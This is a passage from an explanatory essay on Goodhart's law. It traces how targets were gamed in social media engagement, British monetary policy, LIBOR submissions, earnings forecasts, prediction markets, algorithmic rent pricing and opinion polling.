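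Internal documents leave little doubt that increasing the time users spent was once an explicit goal. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube set what it called a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted time spent to rise by 12 per cent the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Slides on Meta's plans for 2017, described by MLex, listed time spent as a "top line goal" and children under 13 as a "big bet", although Instagram's minimum age was 13. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* covers a later trial in Oakland, where one exhibit was a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent".

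Zuckerberg had told Congress that he did not give Instagram's staff goals for increasing the time people spent on the app. On the witness stand, he said that Meta had set such goals early on and later replaced them with "utility and value". Both statements can be true, since the clearest goals date from 2015 to 2017. A 2022 document is harder to explain, because it projects that average daily use of Instagram will grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, reports that Zuckerberg denied these figures were goals and called them milestones that Meta expected to reach if it did good work.

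Zuckerberg defended time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, because people do more of what is useful to them. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, then asked whether people also do more of something when they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said that this could be true but that he did not think it applied to Instagram. Time spent rises whether people find the app useful or are addicted to it, so it cannot settle that disagreement. By contrast, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, said that YouTube regards endless scrolling as a failure, since it means the recommendations are not helping people find what they want.

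The companies also disputed that their products had harmed Kaley. YouTube's lawyer told the jury that she had averaged 29 minutes a day on the site over five years, according to Fortune (2026). Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online* that Meta's lawyer pointed to medical records of a turbulent home life. Both companies argued that she had used their platforms to cope with problems she already had.

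In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent by ten votes to two and awarded Kaley $6 million. A day earlier a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children, in a case largely about sexual predators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) notes that social media addiction has no agreed definition. The Los Angeles judge refused a new trial in June, and AP (2026) reported in July that both companies had appealed.

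Meta settled the largest case in August, before the Oakland trial reached a verdict. It agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years while denying their allegations. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta also accepted design changes, including a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, and an option to have a feed that no algorithm personalises. Strong defaults may matter more than optional tools. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, 1.8 per cent of teenagers used "Take a Break", an optional feature Meta had promoted.

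Thousands of claims remain. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with two teenagers in the autumn as the second Los Angeles trial was beginning. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *Snap settles with two teens during trial* that the next test trials should start in March 2027. A California appeals court also sided with the companies, declining to revive four school districts' claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

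The courts have established less about harm than one might infer from these sums. One jury found that negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, and that verdict is under appeal. A settlement in which the defendant denies the allegations does not show that they are true. At Oakland the states cited a 2021 Meta survey in which 27 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had seen bullying on the platform in a single week, and 21 per cent had felt worse by comparing themselves with others. These are real harms, but the survey cannot show that they came from optimising for time spent. Both sides quoted another survey, in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps and 41 per cent felt positive. It is still only alleged that platforms have caused a general rise in depression among young people. There is much stronger evidence that engagement ranking favours angry political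 posts, including ones that users say they do not want.

### The case for engagement

Engagement also carries information about what people want. Economists usually trust revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, over stated preferences, because people may not do what they say and may give the answer they think the questioner wants to hear. The likes and reposts on X reflected users' values, although the replies did not.

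In spring 2022 a large Chinese short-video platform gave a late-night boost to clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users whom the platform had randomly assigned to the campaign with 100,000 others. Although the campaign was meant to get people to sleep, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the campaign group, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The paper's explanation is that the algorithm had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and that their responses to the reminders made its recommendations more accurate, so they were shown more of these videos. The taste for them seems to have existed already, though a program might also raise engagement by changing people's tastes.

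People can enjoy something and still wish they had chosen differently. A 2023 experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but the second kind left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that optimised only for clicks could therefore lose customers in the long run, though optimising only for ideals would mean recommending many things that nobody opened.

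*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults' descriptions of an ideal news feed partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. Someone may sincerely think that a distant war deserves the top of the page and still not want to read about it after work. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feeds should express, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. This shows that the two methods differ, but not which of them serves users better.

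Ranking by stated preference may also favour views that users already agree with. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the roughly 20 tweets already collected, keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers ranked the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets first, they reduced that hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

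Companies can combine engagement with other signals. Many platforms already ask users about individual posts and use the answers in ranking, and Milli and colleagues cite industry experts who agreed that this can improve user retention. But users click far more often than they answer surveys, so algorithms have much more engagement data to learn from, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

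## What happened when prices became targets?

Goodhart's own example was the money supply, which is a quantity rather than a price. Governments targeted it as a proxy for their goal of stable prices, because they expected slower money growth to bring down inflation. Britain began publishing money targets in 1976, a year after Goodhart's Sydney paper, and the money supply played a key role in policy until 1987, according to *British monetary targets 1976 to 1987*.

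### The money-supply targets

The main target was £M3, which counted cash and the sterling deposits that British residents held in banks. In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government announced that £M3 would grow by 7 to 11 per cent in the coming year and more slowly in each year after that. According to *The origins of the Budget in 1980*, £M3 overshot its target range in the summer of 1980.

Part of the overshoot came from an earlier attempt to hold down £M3. Under a scheme known as the corset, banks paid a penalty if their interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, so they arranged credit for their customers in forms that the money statistics left out. When the government abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and £M3 jumped. The earlier figures had therefore understated how much credit people were getting.

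Higher interest rates, the government's main remedy, were also unreliable. They discourage borrowing, which should slow the growth of money, but they also encourage people to keep savings in a bank, and £M3 included those savings. By 1986 the government had met only two of its last six annual targets for £M3, as a Bank of England lecture acknowledged that year, and one of those only after raising the range. To avoid relying on one measure, it had set a single range for three different measures of money in 1982. *Setting monetary objectives*, which Fforde presented at a conference in New York soon afterwards, describes this change. A Treasury paper from the mid-1980s, *Monetary Policy in the MTFS*, discusses how to explain to the public a decision to let £M3 grow well above its range.

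Inflation, meanwhile, fell from about 18 per cent in 1980 to about 5 per cent in 1983. Monetary policy was tight enough to contribute to a deep recession, although anyone who judged it by £M3 would have thought it far too loose.

It is less clear that targeting caused the breakdown. *The 1981 Budget* points out that the relationship between £M3 and inflation had already failed in the 1970s, before the Thatcher government chose £M3 as its target. Ministers hoped a published target would lower people's expectations of inflation, which could work only if they hit it. The government was also deregulating banking, which would have disturbed the figures even without a target. The corset is better evidence for Goodhart's law, because banks changed their behaviour in direct response to pressure on the number.

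Since 1992 British governments have set a target for inflation itself. Monetary Frameworks, a website that classifies countries' monetary policies, rates Britain as having mostly attained its targets between 1997 and 2023, though inflation overshot in 2011 and from late 2021. A price index is a proxy, but it is much closer to the goal than £M3 was. It is also hard to game, because statisticians collect the prices from shops and the Bank of England can do little to lower the index without lowering inflation.

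### LIBOR

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) lacked that protection, because the banks that supplied the figures could also gain or lose money depending on the result. LIBOR was meant to show what it cost large banks to borrow from one another, and lenders around the world used it to set the interest on mortgages, business loans and derivatives. Each day a panel of banks answered a hypothetical question. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, it asked each bank at what rate it could borrow if it sought and accepted offers from other banks just before 11 a.m. The bank did not have to borrow anything at that rate.

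The organisers ranked the answers, discarded the highest and lowest quarters, and averaged the rest. This trimmed average is meant to stop one absurd answer from distorting the result. It limits a single bank's influence but does not eliminate it.

Suppose seven of eight banks submit 2.90, 2.94, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.08 and 3.12 per cent. The table shows how the benchmark depends on the eighth bank's submission.

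| Eighth bank submits | Figures left after trimming | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2.98 | 2.98, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04 | 3.010 |
| 3.02 | 3.00, 3.02, 3.02, 3.04 | 3.020 |
| 3.10 | 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.08 | 3.035 |

In the last row, the eighth bank's figure is too high to count, but it still raises the benchmark because it pushes another bank's 3.08 into the group that counts. Submitting 5 per cent would have the same effect as submitting 3.10. The movements are tiny, but a trader due to receive three months' interest on $10 billion would gain $250,000 from the move to 3.020 and $625,000 from the move to 3.035. The real panels were usually larger, so one bank had less influence unless it persuaded others to help.

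In 2012 British and American regulators found that Barclays had altered its submissions for two reasons. Its derivatives traders had asked for higher or lower figures to suit their positions. During the financial crisis, the bank had also submitted low figures to avoid looking weaker than its competitors, since each bank's submission was public and journalists read a high one as a sign of trouble. Barclays paid about £290 million in penalties. UBS, a Swiss bank, paid about $1.5 billion later that year.

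Criminal courts found it harder to say what the traders had done wrong. A British jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, of conspiracy to defraud in 2015, and he served five and a half years in prison, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions*. At his trial Hayes admitted asking the people who made the submissions for figures that would help his trades, but said he had asked only for figures within the range of rates at which the bank could really have borrowed. In the example above, that would mean choosing 3.02 over 2.98 when both were honest estimates.

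This defence was central to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a figure influenced by trading advantage could not, as a matter of law, be an honest answer to the LIBOR question. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, often with several defensible answers, and that the jury had to decide whether a submission reflected the submitter's real opinion. The court quashed the convictions of Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over the equivalent euro benchmark. It did not find them innocent, and said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025) reports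 that the Serious Fraud Office chose not to seek a retrial. The office's investigation had produced nine convictions in all, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) reports that five others may be unsafe.

The distinction between lying and choosing a convenient honest figure matters less to anyone relying on the benchmark than it did to Hayes. If every bank chose the honest figure that suited it best, LIBOR would still partly have measured the banks' trading positions. LIBOR was no longer in use by 2024, and the rates that replaced it are harder to move this way. SONIA in Britain and SOFR in the United States are calculated from actual overnight loans, so a bank that wants to shift them has to borrow or lend real money at a bad price.

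### Earnings forecasts

Company managers also have targets to meet. Analysts forecast each company's earnings, or profit, per share, and if a company falls even a cent short, its share price may fall. Investors use earnings per share as a proxy for how well managers are running the business, and the share price then summarises what investors think.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 American financial executives about how they handle this pressure. To avoid missing an earnings target, 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value, and 78 per cent would give up some economic value to keep earnings smooth from one quarter to the next. These decisions are lawful and involve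 no false accounting. They make the current quarter look better but may leave the company worse off.

They reasoned that investors expect a well-run company to be able to find an extra cent somewhere, and assume that a company that can't has serious problems. Once most companies find the cent, investors treat an honest manager who declines to look for it like one who looked and couldn't find it.

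A company can also raise its earnings per share by buying back shares. Suppose it has 100 million shares and is about to report $100 million in profit, or $1.00 a share, when analysts expect $1.01. If it buys and cancels 1 million shares, the same profit is spread over 99 million shares and comes to just over $1.01 a share, ignoring the interest lost on the cash it spent. The company meets the forecast without increasing its profit.

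Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, calculated what each company's earnings per share would have been without any buyback, then compared companies that would have narrowly missed the forecast with those that would have narrowly met it. The two groups should be similar, since a difference of a cent is largely luck. Companies that would have missed were much more likely to buy back shares, and they later reduced employment and investment relative to the others. This is stronger evidence than the survey because it is based on what companies did rather than what executives said they would do. However, it covers only companies close to the forecast, and cutting investment may be sensible if the project was poor.

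### Can traders manipulate a prediction market?

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins implies that the candidate has roughly a 60 per cent chance. Journalists and campaigns quote these prices as forecasts, so a person might buy contracts at a loss just to make a candidate look strong. Politicians in the early twentieth century bet on themselves for this reason.

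Economists long believed that attempts to manipulate prediction market prices would fail. If someone pushes the price to 70 cents when the real chance is 60 per cent, other traders can profit by selling until it falls back. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, tested this in a laboratory by paying some participants more when the price was higher. These manipulators made biased offers, but the other participants adjusted the prices at which they would trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without manipulators.

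*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which manipulation can make prices more accurate on average. A manipulator trades at bad prices, which leaves more money for anyone who knows better, so other traders have more reason to do research. The result depends on those traders having the money and information to take the opposite side. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports laboratory markets in which manipulators with enough money and a strong enough motive misled people who were forecasting from the price.

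Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They used Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency that, at the time, they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers placed random bets in 817 of its markets, on subjects from the American election to the Oscars. They bought "yes" shares in one group of markets until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until it had fallen by 5, and left a third group alone.

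The trades were cheap, and Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than $2 to move. On Manifold, an automatic program sells the shares and adjusts the price by a formula. In the simplest version, the program holds *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares, the price of "yes" is *n*/(*n* + *y*), and each trade must leave the product *n* × *y* unchanged. Suppose the program starts with 1,000 of each, so the price is 0.50. A trader who spends about 105 units of Manifold's currency receives about 201 "yes" shares. The program then holds roughly 1,105 "no" shares and 905 "yes" shares, and the price rises to 0.55. At the exchange rate of the time, that trade would have cost about a dollar.

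The bets opened a gap of 10 percentage points between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups. If other traders corrected random errors quickly, the gap should have closed within hours. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after two months.

Traders pushed prices back, but slowly and only part of the way. Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders treat the price as evidence. Suppose a trader's own estimate of an event's chance is 40 per cent, and she gives that estimate and the market price equal weight. If the price is 50 per cent, she settles on 45. If someone moves the price to 55, she settles on 47.5, which makes her less inclined to bet against the manipulated price than if she had ignored it. If traders relied entirely on the price, it would never go back.

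Their data fit this account. In markets on questions that people could also look up on Metaculus, another forecasting site, 47 per cent of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23 per cent in other markets. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, though in the quarter of markets with the most traders they had recovered only 37 per cent after a week. Some of the differences between types of market were not statistically clear.

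The average market in this experiment had 27 traders, far fewer than the market for an American presidential election. Rasooly and Rozzi also ran a follow-up in 110 markets where the currency was worth real dollars. The price shocks faded there too, apparently somewhat faster, but had not disappeared when the data ended after about a week. The outcome in a market with billions of dollars at stake is hard to predict, because moving the price and moving it back would both cost far more. The laboratory results may also differ because the manipulators there all wanted a higher price, and a predictable bias is easier to correct than a random bet that looks like somebody's honest opinion.

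A market can become less useful just because people suspect manipulation. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants acting as managers used market prices to make decisions. When the managers suspected manipulation, they gave the prices too little weight and made worse decisions, even if nobody had manipulated the market.

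### The Trump bets of 2024

In October 2024, about $30 million in bets on Donald Trump raised the price of a Trump win on Polymarket, where people trade in cryptocurrency and could then bet any amount. Many observers suspected that someone was trying to make Trump appear to have momentum. Polymarket said it had traced the accounts to one French trader and found no evidence of manipulation. The trader said he only wanted to make money, and he made tens of millions of dollars when Trump won.

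*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the odds during the last month of that campaign. Poll-based forecasting models gave Trump a 50 to 51 per cent chance on average. PredictIt, an exchange which capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract, gave him 53 per cent, and exchanges without such a cap gave him 57 to 60 per cent. The paper concludes that caps made the market less accurate, because they stopped profit-seeking traders from outweighing those who bet on the candidate they supported. On Kalshi, a large American exchange, heavy traders whose bets did not follow their politics accounted for most of the volume.

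A single election is weak evidence for this. Trump won, so any forecaster who rated his chances higher looks better afterwards, whether they were well informed or lucky. The episode does show why large bets are hard to police. A trader with good private information and a trader who wants to mislead the public both push the price up by buying, so nobody can tell them apart from the price alone. In the simulations of *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), very large traders distorted prices temporarily. The size or duration of the distortion depended on how much money they had, how stubbornly others held to their views and how much people copied one another. Even a short distortion could matter close to an election if newspapers and donors react to it.

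### Changing the result

A trader can also manipulate the event that decides who gets paid, rather than the price. Polymarket ran daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them using an official sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, while humidity fell sharply. A similar jump had occurred nine days earlier. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and that one trader made more than $21,000 on 15 April by betting against 18 degrees. Another had won $14,000 on the earlier spike, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*.

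The French weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering with the sensor. Members of a weather forum speculated that somebody had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause. Any tampering would have affected more than the bets, because the airport uses the readings to operate safely and some insurance contracts pay out according to them. Like the census in Campbell's Chicago, the sensor had been reliable partly because nobody had much reason to tamper with it. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July 2026.

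Financial prices can serve the same purpose as the sensor. Polymarket offers contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over periods as short as five minutes. If the price is almost exactly where it started with a few seconds left, a small purchase of the currency can decide who wins a much larger sum in bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds signs of such manipulation concentrated in bitcoin, which accounted for most of the $30 million to $40 million bet on these contracts each day by March 2026. Journalism can be a target too. An Israeli reporter said Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about a missile strike.

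Some traders control the event they are betting on. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives, brought its first case of prediction-market manipulation against George Santos, a former congressman. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes the regulator's findings. Kalshi had a contract on whether Santos would attend the president's State of the Union address in February 2026. Santos bought "yes" and then asked his followers on X which suit he should wear. The price rose and he sold at a profit. The next day he posted a video insisting he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying "no". On the day of the address he posted that he was watching from an airport, and he again sold at a profit.

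Santos agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading for three years. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*. Kalshi's rules are stricter than the law and ban anyone with any influence over an event from betting on it. Kalshi has fined candidates in California and Virginia who traded on their own races.

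These sums are small, and all the cases involve events that one person could plausibly alter. Cheating would be much harder with contracts on a national election, so people who try to profit from or influence those markets tend to do it by moving the price.

### Rents and a shared adviser

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends what landlords should charge for each flat. American prosecutors sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them raise rents together. Landlords didn't have to follow the recommendations, and a tenant looking at the listings would have thought each landlord had set rents separately.

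A shared adviser can raise prices without giving anyone orders. Suppose two similar buildings each have 90 tenants paying $1,500 a month, so each earns $135,000. If only one landlord raises the rent to $1,600, nine of her tenants move across the street and her income falls to $129,600. If both raise it, the tenants have nowhere cheaper nearby, so each building loses only two and its income rises to $140,800. Competition normally prevents the increase because neither landlord can count on the other to match it. A program that advises both landlords and has data on their rents can recommend the increase to both at once. Each landlord can see that the advice has worked before and freely accept it.

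RealPage argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did. It said the software also advised lower rents when flats stood empty, and it blamed high rents on a housing shortage. The first point is true, but software can raise rents even when landlords reject many of its recommendations. If a program recommends increases averaging $100 and landlords accept half of them, rents rise by about $50 on average. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* notes that prosecutors also alleged the software had features designed to limit rent cuts. Software that limits cuts more than increases will push rents up over time.

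The White House Council of Economic Advisers calculated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms were costing tenants in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, put the cost of coordination at about $25 a month per flat. They also found evidence for RealPage's side, since buildings that used such software raised rents faster in good times but cut them faster in bad ones, as better-informed landlords would. Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been under full competition, which nobody can observe.

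RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. ProPublica reports that the company agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents and to end the market surveys it had used to collect that data. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that RealPage may still train its models on some of this data if it is at least a year old, and that the software may accept recommendations automatically only if a landlord chooses that setting. The deal also required a court-appointed monitor and a judge's approval.

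Opinions of the settlement differ sharply, though critics and landlords' lawyers agree that it changes little. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* called it a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft told landlords that they could carry on mostly as before. Several large landlords also settled, and a judge entered the final judgment against one of them, LivCor, in mid-2026, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). The federal settlement did not end lawsuits by several states or a class action in Tennessee.

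The main case ended in a settlement, without a ruling on whether RealPage had coordinated rents. If the allegations are right, the case comes close to steering in the sense used here, because one program changed a collective outcome through choices that each landlord was free to make differently. It was only partly covert. Landlords knew they were using the software and paid for it in the hope of earning more, but tenants could not tell from a listing that the building next door used the same program.

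## What happened when opinion polls became targets?

Opinion polls are meant to give an honest reading of what the public thinks, and the headline percentage is a proxy for that. The percentage depends on who answers, how the pollster counts the answers and whether anyone publishes them, and an optimiser can interfere at each point.

Polls attract interference because people act on them long before anyone votes. Donors give to candidates who look able to win, and reporters give those candidates more coverage. Debate organisers use polls to decide who appears. For its presidential debate in June 2024, CNN required candidates to reach 15 per cent in four national polls, among other conditions. A voter whose favourite is polling at 5 per cent may vote tactically for whichever of the two leaders she dislikes less. Candidates use polls to decide whether to stay in the race. A candidate who polls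 badly can lose donations, coverage and a place in debates, and each of those losses may lower the candidate's next poll result.

A poll can mislead because somebody invented or altered the results. It can also mislead when every published figure is genuine but somebody chose which ones to publish, or when the pollster does everything properly but some of the respondents are fake.

### False polls and the Austrian affair

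The best-known allegation of bought polls concerns Sebastian Kurz, Austria's foreign minister in 2016. Prosecutors suspect that he and his circle used public money to help him take over his party, the conservative ÖVP, and then the government. Thomas Schmid, a senior finance ministry official, allegedly devised the scheme, which Austrians call the "Beinschab tool" after the pollster Sabine Beinschab. She would run polls to order, the tabloid *Österreich* would publish them, and the ministry would buy advertisements from the tabloid's owners in return.

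Kurz became party leader in May 2017 and chancellor that December. He resigned in October 2021, days after investigators searched the chancellery, the party's headquarters and the tabloid's offices. Bauquelin (2021) reported in *The Kurz corruption scandal exposes Austria's press freedom problems* that everyone under investigation denied wrongdoing. Schmid and Beinschab have since confessed and become cooperating witnesses. Kurz still denies any involvement.

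Kurier's *ÖVP-Inseratencausa* (2026) describes a 1,435-page analysis of the seized data, which an expert at the prosecutors' office completed in July 2026. According to the analysis, Beinschab ran six rounds of polls in 2016. Schmid or the ministry's spokesman, Johannes Frischmann, told her what the polls should cover, and she invoiced a company that prosecutors regard as part of the tabloid's group. From that autumn the ministry commissioned 14 official studies from her, and she allegedly hid the cost of additional unofficial polls in the bills for those studies.

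*Neuer WKStA-Bericht* (Lindorfer, 2026) compares the files with the confessions. The files confirm that Schmid contributed to the questions and that Frischmann dictated changes to Beinschab by telephone, but the polls Frischmann worked on at that stage were about financial topics, not Kurz. Two of Kurz's advisers allegedly also suggested questions, but nothing so far shows that they knew who was paying.

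Schmid says he acted on Kurz's behalf. In the messages Kurier quotes, Kurz praises a "good poll". In September 2017 he asks whether the tabloid's publisher will report an unflattering one, and Schmid checks and tells him no. The messages show that Kurz cared about what the tabloid printed, but not that he ordered the polls or knew how the ministry paid for them.

It is also unclear how many of the figures were false. A poll is false in the strict sense only if someone changed a number, not if they chose flattering questions or buried a bad result. Kleine Zeitung's *Sophie Karmasin* reports one such allegation, that Karmasin, a pollster who was then a minister, told Beinschab to raise the approval figure for introducing autumn school holidays. Her lawyer rejects the accusations against her and says she knew of no unlawful financing.

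By the summer of 2026 prosecutors had not brought charges over the tabloid's polls, although people involved expected this part of the case to reach court first. An appeal court had acquitted Kurz in 2025 of giving false testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, but that case was about appointments at a state holding company. The news site stol.it noted that the poll investigation continued after the acquittal.

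Researchers at Fribourg and Vienna looked for traces of the alleged deal in news coverage. They analysed about 222,000 political articles that Austrian outlets published between 2012 and 2021, and compared OE24, the tabloid's online paper, with the rest. Suppose that other outlets went from naming Kurz 10 times a week to 20 as he became more prominent. If OE24 also started at 10, it should have reached about 20, and his growing prominence would not explain any mentions above that. *The Austrian political advertisement scandal* (2024) reports that after 2016 OE24 named him 50 to 100 per cent more often than this comparison predicts. In the example, that would be 30 to 40 times a week. OE24's coverage of his rivals also became less favourable, though that effect was weaker.

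The researchers stressed that the pattern they found was consistent with the allegations but did not prove corruption. An editor who admired Kurz, or who noticed that he sold papers, could have produced the same pattern. The study measured only coverage, so it cannot show whether the polls were accurate or whether they won Kurz any votes.

People without a ministry's budget can also falsify polls. In 2026 a website released three invented polls, on the Los Angeles mayor's race, the Wisconsin primary for governor and the Nevada governor's race. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, approvingly shared the one that showed her ahead before the Los Angeles Times exposed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), a report first published by the New York Times, also describes a Florida pollster who admitted moving some respondents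 from the candidate they had named to another one. The firm explained that the first result "did not align with our read of the race".

### How honest polls can mislead

A campaign can mislead people without altering any poll's results. Suppose it commissions five honest polls, and the candidate's measured lead varies with who happens to answer, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the campaign publishes only the best of the five, that poll will overstate the lead by about 3.5 points on average. This is the same regressional failure as in the happiest town example, except that the campaign selects the lucky result on purpose. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, cautions that campaigns may release private polls only when the results suit them.

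Averaging many polls is the usual way to reduce random error, but it does not remove a lean that several firms share. Pollsters call a firm's habitual lean its house effect. In June 2025, Strength In Numbers' *How to rig a polling average* compared polls of Donald Trump's net approval, the percentage who approve of him minus the percentage who disapprove. Over the previous month, eight firms with Republican ties had given him figures 9 points better than other firms had.

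Suppose non-partisan polls show a president's net approval at −10, partisan polls show it at −1, and nobody's opinion changes for two months. Two of the ten published polls are partisan in the first month, and five are in the second. The table shows three ways of averaging them.

| Method | Month 1 (2 of 10 partisan) | Month 2 (5 of 10 partisan) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 | −5.5 | 2.7 |
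| Partisan polls count a quarter as much | −9.5 | −8.2 | 1.3 |
| House effect subtracted | −10.0 | −10.0 | 0 |

The plain average of the polls shows a president gaining ground when only the mix of pollsters has changed. Giving partisan polls less weight halves the false gain, and subtracting their 9-point lean removes it.

The real effects were of a similar size. Strength In Numbers calculated its own average with and without the correction, and Trump's net approval was 2 points higher without it. In the uncorrected version, his net approval stayed above zero until mid-March 2025, a month longer than in the corrected one. Decision Desk HQ's average, which has no such correction, briefly turned positive in early June after a run of Republican-aligned polls, while an average of strictly non-partisan polls did not move. Decision Desk HQ defends its method by arguing that corrections require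 many subjective decisions, sometimes with too little data to justify one choice over another.

That defence is somewhat persuasive. A house effect is the difference between one firm's results and those of other firms, and nobody knows how far a firm's results are from the truth until people vote. If most firms err in the same direction, the correction will move an accurate outlier's results towards their error.

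### Were the averages flooded?

Many Democrats believed that Republican firms did this deliberately before the 2022 midterms, "flooding the zone" with favourable polls to suggest momentum. Senate polls swung towards Republicans by about 3.5 points in the final weeks, and Democrats then did better than expected.

Split Ticket's *Are GOP-Leaning Pollsters Biasing The Averages* (2024) tested the claim by comparing the average of all polls in each Senate race with the average of the non-partisan ones. Including partisan polls moved the figures towards Republicans by only 0.3 points on average, which could easily be chance. The largest effect was 2.4 points, in Pennsylvania, where the eventual winner, the Democrat John Fetterman, led by 1.9 points in the non-partisan polls but trailed by 0.5 in the full average. Split Ticket publishes averages itself, so it has an interest in defending them, but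 even its figures show that the problem was real in one important race.

It attributes the "red wave" story mostly to commentators who remembered earlier polling misses and expected another in the same direction. The story led Democratic donors to give up on Mandela Barnes, who was running for the Senate in Wisconsin, although the polling averages never showed a national wave.

The accusation returned in 2024, but the evidence for it was weaker. Before the election, Split Ticket found that using only high-quality, non-partisan polls would have left its averages unchanged or moved them towards Trump. AAPOR's task force on the 2024 polls later found that 611 polls from the last two weeks had overstated Democrats' margins by 2.7 points, so any effect Republican polls had on the averages would have brought them closer to the result.

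Republican firms were slightly more accurate that year, but this is not good evidence that they measured opinion better. As AAPOR points out, firms that tend to publish numbers favourable to Republicans will look accurate whenever other polls lean towards Democrats, and inaccurate when those polls don't.

### Herding

Pollsters also have reputations to protect. A firm may lose clients if it alone is wrong, but it attracts little blame if the other firms are wrong too, so it may be tempted to nudge an odd result towards the consensus. This practice, called herding, makes each poll look better but makes the average of the polls less accurate, because a result adjusted to match the others adds no information.

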